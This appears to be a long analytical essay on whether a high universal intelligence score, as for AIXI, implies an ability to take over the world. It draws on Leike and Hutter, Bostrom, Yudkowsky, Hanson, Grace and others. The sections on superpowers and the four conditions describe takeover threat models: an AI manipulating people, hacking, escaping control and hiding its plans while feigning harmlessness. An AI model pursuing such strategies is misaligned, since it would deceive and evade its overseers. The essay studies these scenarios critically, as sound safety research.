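Corollary 14 keeps the agent fixed and changes the measure. For any given AIXI, there is an environment that gives zero reward forever after that AIXI's first move and full reward forever after any other first move. If the measure puts 99% of its weight on this environment and 1% on the ordinary mixture, that AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy with a different first move scores at least 0.99.

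Leike and Hutter prove in Corollary 15 that, for any computable policy and any chosen margin, there is a reference machine on which the policy's intelligence score is within that margin of the maximum. Their example is a policy that does nothing, which scores close to the maximum on a suitable machine.

Pareto optimality does not require weights, but it cannot single out AIXI because every policy is Pareto optimal. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If another policy differs from a given policy after some history, there is a computable environment that produces that history, then gives the given policy full reward and the other none. No other policy can therefore do at least as well in every environment.

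Which agent gets the highest score depends on the reference machine. On some machines an idle agent gets the exact maximum, so the maximum does not in general imply the ability to take over. Anyone defending that inference must restrict the choice of machine.

### Natural machines and shared data

The obvious restriction is to exclude rigged machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They describe Markus Müller's attempt to find a stable distribution over universal machines based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such distribution exists.

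Another idea is to require short compilers, the programs that let one machine run another's programs. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the length of the compilers their constructions need. For running ordinary programs on the indifference machine, the bound is m extra bits, where m is the lifetime in steps, so a lifetime of a million steps gives a bound of a million bits. A limit on compiler length could exclude that machine. For the dogmatic machine, the bound is only −log<sub>2</sub> ε, rounded up, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01 and 20 bits for a millionth. An ordinary machine can simulate the dogmatic one using a description of the original machine, the dogma and ε, plus a constant number of bits. Since "do nothing" is about as short as a dogma can be, a limit on compiler length would have to be very strict to exclude idleness. Leike and Hutter add that such a limit only moves the problem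 to the choice of machine for measuring the compilers.

There is still good reason to expect better behaviour from a machine that nobody has rigged. A program that gives zero reward forever once the agent stops being idle should be about as long as one that gives full reward forever instead, so the possible loss and gain should roughly offset each other. This is only a plausibility argument, because a difference of a few bits in program length could change the agent's decision.

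*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that people settle on a shared machine that reflects their common knowledge. Each person could still write programs in a preferred language and translate them with an interpreter. The paper argues that if people choose the shared machine well, the exact choice matters little. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) relies on data instead. If one first feeds in all existing scientific knowledge, later predictions hardly depend on the machine.

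Both proposals concern prediction, where the choice of machine adds only a bounded number of errors. AIXI also has to act, and Leike and Hutter show that no comparable guarantee is possible for its behaviour. The next observation corrects a wrong prediction about it, but AIXI can hold a wrong belief about an action indefinitely if it never tries that action.

Practice helps most when an ordinary agent takes an unusual test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) states that AIXI will score highly on any reference machine if agents are allowed to train on samples before the test. In Corollary 14, an agent whose usual first move failed in several practice runs would choose a different one, provided each run started afresh.

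Training is less reliable when the agent's starting beliefs are rigged, as in Corollary 13. Records of harmless departures from idleness would refute the simple dogma at once, but they would not refute a slightly longer one, in which the agent may do anything until training ends at step one million and any later departure from idleness leads to hell. The training data cannot be evidence against this threat, because the threat makes no difference until training is over. Specifying it takes little more than the number one million. Nobody would choose a machine that rigs the agent's beliefs this way by accident, so training data and a machine chosen without that aim probably deal with the known bad cases together. This supports treating a high score as evidence of ability, but showing that the score entails ability would require a proof that covers every admissible machine.

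### Exploration and traps

More exploration can address this problem. An agent called BayesExp explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn enough. Another method, Thompson sampling, picks an environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. Both agents are asymptotically optimal in some sense: in every computable environment, their value approaches the best still achievable from their current position, at least on average. Leike and Hutter note that for BayesExp this holds on any reference machine. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes occasional random actions for Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that also predicts its own behaviour. The agent then comes within some margin of optimal, and the margin depends on how often it acts at random.

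None of these agents is AIXI. AIXI already explores as much as is worthwhile under its starting beliefs, so exploring more can only lower its expected score. The agent with the highest score is therefore different from an agent that eventually acts well in every environment, and an argument that an agent could take over cannot combine the guarantees of both.

More exploration is also dangerous. A bad guess in the coin game loses one round, but some mistakes on Earth are permanent. A trap is a situation that an agent cannot leave and in which its rewards stay low. Asymptotic optimality does not protect against traps, because it compares an agent only with the best policy from its present position. If people locked a machine in a box where no policy could escape or earn any reward, anything the machine did would be optimal.

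Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that explores enough is certain to be destroyed or incapacitated, as long as no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever. For anything the agent has tried only a few times, there is a computable environment that matches all its experience so far but in which one more try would bring maximal reward forever. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must therefore keep trying everything it has recurring chances to try. If one of those things carries at least a 1% risk of destruction each time, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%, and with unlimited attempts it falls to zero. The agent can escape this only by losing the ability to destroy itself, which for an advanced agent in the real world would be a severe loss of capacity. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether jumping from a great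 enough height would let him fly, but he never tested it. Cohen and colleagues think AIXI may be similarly reasonable when it stops exploring.

This matters for takeover because a failed attempt would probably end in a trap. People who caught a machine trying to seize control would probably switch it off or restrict it, so it could not learn from repeated failures as it might in a game. Neither kind of agent is guaranteed to succeed, because AIXI may never test its beliefs about conflict and an agent that does test them may be shut down as a result.

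Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving exploration to a mentor, such as a trusted person. Their agent, Mentee, eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a related agent that also defers to mentors, on a share of its steps that shrinks toward zero. These guarantees are better suited to ordinary work than to taking over the world, because no available mentor knows how to take over the world, and doing as well as the mentor therefore does not imply being able to do it.

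### An agent outside its own world

No computer can run AIXI, so the class of environments it considers does not include AIXI itself, and none of its hypotheses describes a world in which a physical machine computes its actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but does not think that the game is simulating him. AIXI assumes that nothing in the world can change its policy. But a real machine depends on chips and electricity, and people could unplug it or rewrite its code.

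However, AIXI can represent something like death. Its hypotheses include environments that may stop producing observations, so the probabilities of the next observation can sum to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance of dying. They prove that, for a reward-maximising agent, dying is equivalent to entering a state with zero reward forever. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. Shifting the rewards to between −1 and 0 makes death the best outcome available, so the agent seeks it.

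But AIXI learns about this risk in a distorted way, because it only ever observes its own survival. If each step carries a 10% risk of death, the chance of surviving 50 steps is about 0.5%. An agent that has survived them will therefore raise its odds that it is in a safe version of the same world, rather than the risky one, by a factor of about 194. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of the danger on its actual path falls towards zero whatever the true risk. It may still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it if it has never jumped. But an agent that had survived several dangerous moves against people could become badly overconfident about the next one.

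This does not prove that an AIXI on Earth would fail to protect its hardware. It might learn that damage to a certain box tends to precede bad results, and avoid such damage without understanding that the box computes its actions. Wyeth and Hutter are similarly cautious about a variant called joint AIXI, which uses a single model to predict both its own actions and its observations. They show that it can fail to learn a world that repeats each action back as a reward, but only for certain uncomputable sequences of actions, which the agent may never produce. Whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments is an open question.

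AIXI's standard guarantees also fail when the world contains other AIXIs, since these too are outside its class. Adding them to the class starts a loop, because once agent 1 allows for agent 2's policy, its own best policy changes, and agent 2 must then change its policy in response, and so on. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) look for a class that already contains the agents that reason about it. Their agents form beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and predict their own actions along with everything else. They prove that there is a predictor that can reason consistently about programs that use the same predictor. Their agents can cooperate with exact copies of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, where betrayal is the best choice under standard game theory.

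This largely answers the objection that a universal agent cannot think of itself as part of the world, although no computer could run the ideal agents in full. It gives much less support to the inference from high intelligence scores to the ability to take over. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents' predictions come to match what happens on the path the agents actually follow, and that the agents' policies approach a best response to their own beliefs. But the agents can still be wrong about what would have happened on another path.

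### How the score's authors use it now

In their 2026 report, Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, rely on the score for much less than the takeover argument does. They use it non-literally, to make sense of what happens as one judges intelligence by larger and larger sets of tasks. They also mention the criticism that average success over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for systems meant to have an impact in this one. One could count only tasks of present or future human interest, but they warn that strictly limiting the measure this way would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees.

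Their working definition of superintelligence instead requires a system to outperform large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. To illustrate the level, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. A system that met this standard would presumably be very good at planning and persuasion, since people do both. But that would follow from the definition, which already covers human activities, and not from the universal intelligence score.

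They also caution that a more specialised algorithm, such as a large neural network, may do better than AIXI on a particular benchmark. AIXI is certain to overtake such specialists only once the set of tasks is broad enough, and only if it has received the same training data. Taking over Earth is one task in one environment, so a narrower system with a lower score might be better at it than AIXI.

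## The reply that a general optimiser obtains what it lacks

A defender of the takeover argument can accept all of this mathematics and still reply that a capable agent can get what it lacks. If it cannot persuade people, it can study persuasion, hire someone persuasive, or earn enough money to manage without persuasion. The transfer claim holds that general problem-solving ability carries over to takeover abilities in this way, by supplying whatever inputs are missing. A careful defender would grant that a high scorer may start with none of the takeover abilities and claim only that it can find a way to get each one.

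### Six superpowers

The best-known version comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book's sixth chapter, summarises his argument that an AI system might have very uneven skills but could use a few strong ones to develop others. For example, a system that excelled at AI research could give itself social skills. Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world.

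| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and defeating opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and talking its way out of human control |
| Hacking | Stealing money, hardware and infrastructure, or escaping |
| Technology research | Developing weapons, surveillance and space transport |
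| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

A comment on *Superintelligence 8* describes some ways an AI could use the abilities it has to gain those it lacks. An AI with superhuman social skills could get human researchers to improve it. An AI only as persuasive as a person could probably do the same with enough money, which it could earn or steal.

Bostrom makes a similar point about kinds of mind, according to *Superintelligence 5*, an earlier guide in the series. A large group of well-organised minds is best at work that divides into parts, while a mind of higher quality than ours can do things that people in practice cannot. Their direct reach therefore differs, but their indirect reach is the same because each could eventually create the other.

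This argument relies on the very demanding premise that the AI already has at least one superpower, which Bostrom defines as an ability that substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that was more persuasive than all the world's politicians, advertisers and preachers together could presumably obtain money and engineers. But a high universal intelligence score does not guarantee even one superpower. Indirect reach also concerns what an agent could do eventually, and an agent in a conflict may not have enough time.

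Intelligence amplification looks like the most useful superpower to start with, since a more intelligent agent might acquire the others more easily. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a long argument about it between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. At 10% a year, an investor who spends the interest collects five times the original stake over 50 years. One who reinvests it continuously ends up with about 148 times the stake, because growth now depends on the amount already there:

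$$\frac{dy}{dt} = m\,y, \qquad y = e^{mt}$$

People have never been able to rewrite their own brains, but an AI that could rewrite its own program would have this kind of feedback. Feedback alone does not ensure fast growth, though. If growth depended on the square root of y instead, the same stake would grow only about twelvefold. Yudkowsky himself gives examples of self-improvement that stalls. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can speed itself up once but no further. EURISKO, an early AI system that revised its own rules of thumb, also ran out of useful changes. He expects a self-improving AI to "either flatline or blow up", because only a narrow range of diminishing returns would produce progress at a pace people could follow.

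More recent writers tend to expect slower improvement than an overnight jump. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that few people now find such a jump plausible, since experiments take time. It still treats three years of progress in one year as a serious possibility, which could turn 10 million digital workers into about 270 million. *When Machines Improve Machines* adds that even a million times as many agents writing software would soon run short of hardware and energy. Rapid improvement would then depend on the wider economy, which an AI could not speed up just by thinking.

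Yudkowsky bases his case on a more general concept, optimisation power, which is a process's ability to bring about specific situations that would be very unlikely to arise by chance. An agent has about 20 bits of optimisation power if it reliably achieves a result that random actions would achieve once in a million tries. The concept suits the transfer claim well because persuading, earning and fighting are all ways of steering the world towards improbable results.

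However, the number of bits depends on which situations one counts. Deep Blue reliably reached winning positions that random moves would almost never reach against a strong opponent, but it could do nothing outside chess. Describing success in both chess and politics as optimisation does not show that an agent able to succeed at one can learn to succeed at the other. Hanson objects that no research community has tested the concept, and he prefers models from the study of economic growth. Yudkowsky replies that those models treat the human brain as a black box that nobody opens or improves, an assumption that a self-improving AI would break. Both points seem right, so no well-tested theory supports the claim that ability in one domain transfers to others.

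### Chimpanzees and culture

The main evidence for transfer comes from human history. In his short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), Bostrom attributes human dominance to ingenious brains rather than strong muscles or sharp teeth, and he credits the same brains with complex societies and accumulated technology. People developed banking and spaceflight even though evolution had not prepared them for either.

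Yudkowsky adds that the biological difference between humans and chimpanzees is fairly small. Their brains have a similar architecture, although the human brain is three times as large as that of a typical primate our size, and its prefrontal cortex is six times as large. If such a small change led to cities and rockets, a further change might lead to something as far beyond us as those are beyond chimpanzees. Yudkowsky calls this evidence only suggestive.

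*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* finds the comparison compelling but notes that it is a sample of one. Other comparisons are less favourable. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who observes that brains grew much more before humans appeared, without a similar gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to us with a man's to a mouse, and Davis asks whether an elephant's to a mouse might be the better comparison. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, similarly notes that elephants are cleverer than gnats but do not rule them.

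The timing of human success is also evidence against explaining it by brains alone. People with brains much like ours lived with stone tools for tens of thousands of years, and changes in innate intelligence almost certainly explain little or none of the enormous gains since the industrial revolution. Human power grew as people accumulated knowledge and passed it on. Grace imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, and Bob, an average person in modern America who can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of Bob's advantage comes from other people's intelligence, and from the money, trade and communications that let him benefit from it.

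Hanson also uses culture to explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Culture brings only small benefits until a species has enough of it, and then the benefits build on one another. Chimpanzees have some culture but never reached that threshold. On this account, a small difference in brains could put the two species on opposite sides of the threshold, even if the difference is too small to explain human power directly.

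A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* objects that Palaeolithic humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. This suggests an early advantage, but the migrants also relied on fire, clothing and various stone tools, which people had to learn to make and use from one another. Brains and culture both help explain the spread, since a chimpanzee could not use this accumulated knowledge, and even a brilliant human without it would have trouble getting water.

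The obvious answer to the cultural objection is that AI inherits human culture as text. A new system does not need to rediscover metallurgy or accounting, because people have written them down. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will extract information from humanity's stock of knowledge more easily than people do, and will coordinate better. The answer is strong for written knowledge, and AI may be better placed than the comparison with individual humans suggests.

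Grace also identifies parts of that inheritance that AI might not get by reading. People copy habits, learn directly from one another and use objects whose design contains knowledge nobody has spelled out. A factory owner benefits from its builders' work without being able to explain all of it. Bob's power also depends on his job, rights and relationships, and people might deny an AI most of these.

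A second difficulty is scale. A person who became twice as clever would probably earn a larger share of the technology that everyone else uses, but would not get technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. Grace allows for exceptions in fields where the best individual sets the limit. If no person can solve a mathematics problem harder than level 9, then humanity as a whole cannot solve one at level 10, and the first AI to do so surpasses everyone at once.

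However, an AI need not act alone. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that copying software takes few resources, so a large population of capable systems could appear quickly and gain collective power if its members cooperated. They could divide up work and build on each other's discoveries, much as people in a society do.

This reply greatly weakens the cultural objection to the possibility of takeover, but it gives less support to the inference from a high score to the ability to take over. The universal mixture contains no knowledge about Earth in particular, so human culture, the millions of copies and the means to run them are extra inputs. Two agents with equal scores could differ enormously in power if only one had read what humans have written.

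### Success in this world or in every world

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* criticises Bostrom's book for using three quite different conceptions of intelligence, including the ability to perform most human cognitive tasks and a quantity measurable on a single scale. The choice of definition determines what a defender of the transfer claim still has to prove.

If intelligence means success at goals in the actual world, including goals that require controlling it, then a system with the highest intelligence can take over almost by definition, if any system can. But the definition is no evidence that anyone will build such a system. An AI that proved theorems and wrote software better than any person would not qualify on those abilities alone.

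If intelligence instead means average success over possible worlds, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, the argument needs a further premise that a high average implies success in this world, from the position the agent would occupy. Position matters because the formalism treats the agent's body as part of the environment. The agent only sends signals, and the environment determines whether those signals move an army or put words on a screen. The same policy, with the same score, can therefore have great power or almost none.

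The transfer claim is meant to supply this bridging premise, but Hanson doubts that there is a single ability to transfer. He takes "intelligence" to cover practically all mental tasks, and thinks a comprehensive theory of it would be much like a comprehensive theory of "betterness". People can make better bridges and better soup, but no engineer has a general method for making things better.

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's suggestion that the brain uses many distinct modules for each task. This could explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If every test draws on 50 of the same 100 modules, a person with good modules will score well on most tests, even without a master ability. Improving an AI built this way would require improving a great many parts.

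The comparison with betterness probably goes too far, because learning and planning are mechanisms that help with a wide range of tasks, whereas good bridges and good soup share no mechanism. AIXI is a single rule for prediction and choice that can cover every computable environment, given unlimited computing power. Whether machines with limited computing power have anything comparable is an empirical question that depends on how far training on some tasks improves performance on others.

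Critics also object that defining intelligence as average success makes it true by definition that greater intelligence never lowers an agent's average success, when this should be tested. Cleverness can be a disadvantage, as when a negotiator who is obviously too simple to cheat wins trust that a cleverer one cannot. Legg and Hutter's measure handles this case by giving the simple negotiator a higher score in that environment. One could instead define intelligence by processes such as planning and abstraction, and then investigate how much success they bring. The two definitions might rank nearly all agents the same way, but only evidence could show that.

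Bales and colleagues avoid the dilemma by dropping the idea of a unified general intelligence. Their version of the risk argument requires only that systems have "supercapability", their term for high capability at tasks useful for gaining power. This argument is simpler and does not depend on the universal intelligence score, but it requires evidence about each of those tasks.

### Four conditions for getting a missing ability

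The bridging premise is easier to assess in parts. An agent that lacks a takeover ability can be expected to obtain it in time if four conditions hold:

1. The agent sees that the ability would help.
2. It has a route to learn, buy or borrow the ability.
3. It survives its failures while learning.
4. Its opponents do not respond faster than it improves.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four conditions has an independent 80% chance of holding. The chance that all four hold is then 41%. But an agent with three independent ways to reach its goal, each with a 41% chance of working, would have about a 79% chance of succeeding by at least one. Bostrom's list of superpowers is persuasive partly because it offers so many ways to succeed. These ways are unlikely to be independent, however, since people who catch an AI stealing money will also stop believing what it tells them.

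A capable planner that has read about human affairs would be very unlikely to overlook the value of money and allies. But not every useful system plans so broadly. Grace describes a machine made of a huge number of "if X, then Y" responses, which might reliably tidy a house or run a social media account. It would not tend to look for new ways to reach its goal, so it might never try to acquire an ability its designers left out.

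Finding a route is harder, because every route uses something the agent already has. The agent needs money to buy persuasion, and it needs someone willing to deal with it to earn that money. Grace notes that the income from an AI's work may go to its owner, and that an AI without legal rights may be at a disadvantage in trade and politics. At least one route has to work from the agent's starting position, and people might provide that route themselves. Bales and colleagues suggest that humans may voluntarily give up power to useful systems, as when a military hands over control of its drones. An AI given power this way would need much less skill to become dangerous, but its power would come largely from the decision to trust it.

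How much an agent risks by failing depends on what it is practising. An AI that works in sales can learn from thousands of rejected offers without alarming anyone. It cannot practise overthrowing a government in the same way, because people may permanently stop it after the first attempt they detect. Simulations and history books might replace some of this practice, if the conflicts they describe are similar enough to the real one.

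Opponents can respond in ways that make a superhuman skill much less useful. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one commenter worries about a trading AI that gathers trillions of dollars. Another replies that the world would sooner close its stock markets, or make traders appear in person and sign on paper, than tolerate such dominance. Grace suggests that if AI had little room to improve on human performance, better advertisements might soon meet better resistance, and brilliant AI prosecutors might face brilliant AI defence lawyers. She guesses that there is a lot of room but considers the question open. She also argues that AI should be compared with people who have the best available AI tools. In the scenario Hanson criticises, one small team and its AI would have to become better at theft or innovation than the rest of the world combined, including all other AIs.

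In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI prepares in secret and pretends to be harmless until its plan is ready, so its opponents do not know that they should respond. But secrecy limits what the AI can buy, whom it can recruit and how openly it can practise. Secrecy is most useful for a plan that needs little outside help, because an AI that lacks many inputs has to take more actions that people could notice.

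An agent that plans broadly and knows about human society would probably see the value of an ability it lacks. We need evidence about particular systems and the people who would oppose them to judge whether the other three conditions hold. That evidence may differ for knowledge, social influence, planning and physical resources.

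## Knowledge that reasoning alone cannot supply

A high-scoring agent can get some of the knowledge it lacks just by thinking, but only what its data and assumptions already imply. If those leave a question open, the agent has to observe something new or run an experiment, however intelligent it is.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky takes an extreme view of how little observation a superintelligence would need. In his short story *That Alien Message*, he writes that by the third frame of a falling apple, one connected to a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though it might still prefer Newton's mechanics. It might need only one frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

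A computational physicist who writes as titotal went through this passage step by step and found it wrong, or at least misleading. The early frames carry a lot of information. In two pictures of a slowly turning apple, the middle of a red patch moves further than its edges, while markings vanish on one side and appear on the other, so an agent could infer that the patch is a solid three-dimensional object. A third frame reveals a change of speed. At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped from rest falls about 0.5 cm between the first two frames and 1.6 cm between the next two, and the difference gives its acceleration. But a great many laws of motion fit that single number. More frames soon stop helping, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing.

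Under Newton's law, masses attract each other, but a webcam cannot show this. Two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10<sup>−12</sup> newtons. This would move each apple about a nanometre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. (titotal's figure for the movement is more than ten times smaller, apparently because of an error in dividing by the apple's mass, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The camera shows two objects of slightly different mass falling side by side at the same rate, without moving towards each other. To an agent that has never heard of the Earth, this looks like evidence against Newtonian gravity.

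Simpler explanations also fit. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or objects might speed up unless something stops them. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the agent would have to postulate an unseen body some 10<sup>25</sup> times heavier than anything in view. Even then it could not tell how the force depends on distance, because no webcam could detect the change in the Earth's pull over a fall of one metre. The pull grows by about three parts in ten million under Newton's law, and by about five parts if the force follows an inverse cube.

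General relativity is further out of reach, because in everyday conditions its predictions are almost identical to Newton's. Astronomers could tell the theories apart because Mercury's orbit turns about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and because starlight bends by about a two-thousandth of a degree as it grazes the Sun. Finding these effects took centuries of telescope observations and photographs taken during an eclipse. Even to measure the gravitational attraction between two objects on Earth, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

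titotal's post also includes a trick. It shows the reader a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, and reveals near the end that both are computer-generated, by programs with neither theory of gravity in their code. An agent that "discovered" general relativity in them would have found something that wasn't there.

Yudkowsky's claim is stronger than these objections suggest. The rival hypothesis of an accelerating spaceship is close to Einstein's own starting point, which was that nobody in a small closed room could tell such acceleration from gravity. Light and heavy apples fall at the same rate, which supports that idea, so an agent watching apples might take the first step towards general relativity quite early. But the theory also depends on the speed of light being finite and the same for every observer. Light crosses a room in about ten nanoseconds, while a webcam frame lasts about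 33 milliseconds.

### How many bits are enough

A common reply is that titotal imagines a clever human physicist, whereas a superintelligence would be more like AIXI and would consider every computable hypothesis. The equations of modern physics might fit into less than a kilobyte. A few images contain megabytes of data, which seems more than enough to identify so short a theory.

For AIXI, part of Yudkowsky's claim is true before the camera is even on. Any computable version of general relativity already has some weight in the universal mixture, so it is always on the list. But a place on the list tells the agent nothing about what to do. What matters is how the weight of a theory A compares with that of a rival B after the agent has seen the data:

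$$\log_2 \frac{P(A \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})} = K(B) - K(A) + \log_2 \frac{P(\text{data} \mid A)}{P(\text{data} \mid B)}$$

Suppose A is a constant downward acceleration and B is Newton's law plus an unseen Earth, which takes 100 more bits to describe. Both predict the same pixels to within the camera's precision, so the last term is zero whether the recording takes up a megabyte or a terabyte, and AIXI still favours A by 2<sup>100</sup> to 1. Only bits that the two theories predict differently can change the odds between them, so the rejoinder is mistaken in relying on the total number of bits in the recording.

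The reply is stronger for a longer and richer recording. A video of an apple falling in a forest also contains shadows, colours, moving leaves and sky. One deeper theory that explains all of these might be shorter than a separate rule for each, and AIXI would then give it more weight. Nobody has calculated whether this would be enough. The bits that describe the planet and the camera also add to a theory's length, so AIXI might give more weight to strange physics with a simple camera than to our physics with a complicated one.

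titotal seems right about three frames, and the question of how much an ideal reasoner could learn from a gigabyte of ordinary video remains open. titotal also accepts that an AI could work out the laws of physics far faster than people did, given the same experiments. But even the exact maximum score does not imply knowledge of a fact that the agent's observations leave undetermined. The agent might not go looking for it either, since AIXI explores only when it expects this to increase its total reward.

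### Chaos and prediction

Even an agent that knows the laws of physics cannot predict some facts about the future. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) introduces an investigation of this limit by the research group AI Impacts. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the whole future. In a chaotic system, however, small errors grow exponentially, so this intellect could not calculate the whole future if its measurements were even slightly inexact.

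Suppose the error starts at ε and grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, in each period of length τ. A forecast remains useful until the error reaches some tolerable size E. This happens after a time

$$T = \tau \ln \frac{E}{\varepsilon}$$

If the agent measures a million times more precisely, T grows by τ × ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 periods. A further millionfold improvement adds only another 13.8 periods.

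| Improvement in initial precision | Extra periods of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 |
| 1,000 times | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 13.8 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 times | 27.6 |

Weather is the standard example. Simulations of the atmosphere are fairly reliable for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess from local climate records. Heninger and Johnson note that short-range forecasts have improved roughly linearly. They guess that this is because computing power has grown exponentially while the problem gets exponentially harder, as the formula would suggest.

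Better instruments cannot extend the forecast forever, because quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can know the starting state. An error the size of an atom, about 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, grows to a metre in 23 periods. The forecast therefore lasts less than half a minute if a period is a second, and about two decades if it is a year. Chaos hampers a plan more when errors grow quickly in the systems the plan relies on.

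How much unpredictability limits an agent also depends on whether the agent can correct its course. A ship's captain cannot predict the waves an hour ahead but can still cross an ocean, because he keeps looking and steering. An agent that measures the system again after every period starts each forecast afresh, so its error grows by at most a factor of e between measurements. In some chaotic systems, it could even use a small push at the right moment to produce large effects later. But it needs continuous access to the system, and opponents who are also watching can counteract what it does.

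Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that an agent can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, as climate records do for weather, although in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably. They also report that single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically. It is unsettled whether the whole brain does, but they think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable in principle, which would make precise long-term control over a person harder. Chaos is therefore a serious problem for a takeover plan that depends on a long chain of exact events the agent cannot observe or correct, but a much smaller one for an agent that can respond to events as they happen.

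### Experiments in real time

Genewein and colleagues list several limits on superintelligence, including the speed of light and problems that no computer can solve. Three of the limits they list concern gathering new data. The physical world runs in real time, so an agent has to wait for any process it cannot simulate precisely enough, such as the growth of an organism or the response of an economy. Measurements have finite precision. Moving and assembling matter takes time and energy, and some arrangements of matter are impossible to build.

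Waiting for experiments can cancel most of the benefit of fast thought. If experiments take up half of a project's time, an agent that thinks a thousand times faster only about doubles the project's speed. If they take up a tenth, the project goes about ten times as fast.

An intelligent experimenter can also reduce the waiting by choosing better experiments. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 substances produces some harmless colour change, even when mixed with others. Testing them one by one could take 999 tests. A better method is to number the substances in binary and make ten mixtures, one for each digit, containing all the substances with a 1 in that digit. The ten results give the number of the right substance. A laboratory can run all ten tests at the same time, so the search takes one round. But no method can guarantee finding the substance with nine yes-or-no tests, because nine answers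 can distinguish only 512 cases.

Genewein and colleagues apply the same reasoning to new concepts and call the result the embodied bottleneck. An AI might propose physical laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but it would have to test them at the speed of chemical reactions and living things. This bottleneck matters most if current systems also face what they call an abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that AI trained mainly on human writing can only recombine human concepts. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's systems, but with only pre-Newtonian science. They find it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

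That is an intuition about a model nobody has built, and they treat the barrier as an open question. They also warn that their list of limits rarely settles whether superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as "curing" ageing. The limits show that gathering knowledge of the world takes time, which might mean weeks for one question and decades for another.

### Starting from the human record

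In practice, an AI would start with the human record, including the results of centuries of experiments, rather than with three frames of an apple. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) observes that the data for great discoveries, among them Darwin's theory and plate tectonics, often existed before anyone had the insight to explain it. If the same is true of future discoveries, an AI might make many of them without running any experiments.

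Einstein's case seems to support this. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can’t jump* (2026) that Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by generalising from observations, and could not have deduced its axioms because deductions start from axioms. He concludes that discovery also takes abduction, the invention of a new explanation, and that large language models (LLMs) are structurally incapable of it. The point about Einstein's data supports Yudkowsky, because it means that a mind can sometimes get very far on scarce data, and the point about LLMs concerns only one kind of machine.

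Other theories had to wait for a measurement. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) contrasts Einstein with the physicist Max Planck, who had to propose a possibility that classical theory did not contain after observation decisively contradicted one of its predictions. The prediction followed from the theory's own assumptions, so someone with only the theory would have had no reason to doubt it. The human record contains a lot of knowledge, but nobody can therefore say in advance which of the remaining questions it already answers.

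Researchers have begun to test how much a machine can find in such a record by training models only on texts from before a discovery. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested a cut-off of 1911 to see whether a model could rediscover general relativity, which Einstein presented in 1915. Philip Ball reviewed the early attempts in *Nature* in 2026, and 张 (2026) summarised their results for a Chinese newspaper in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*.

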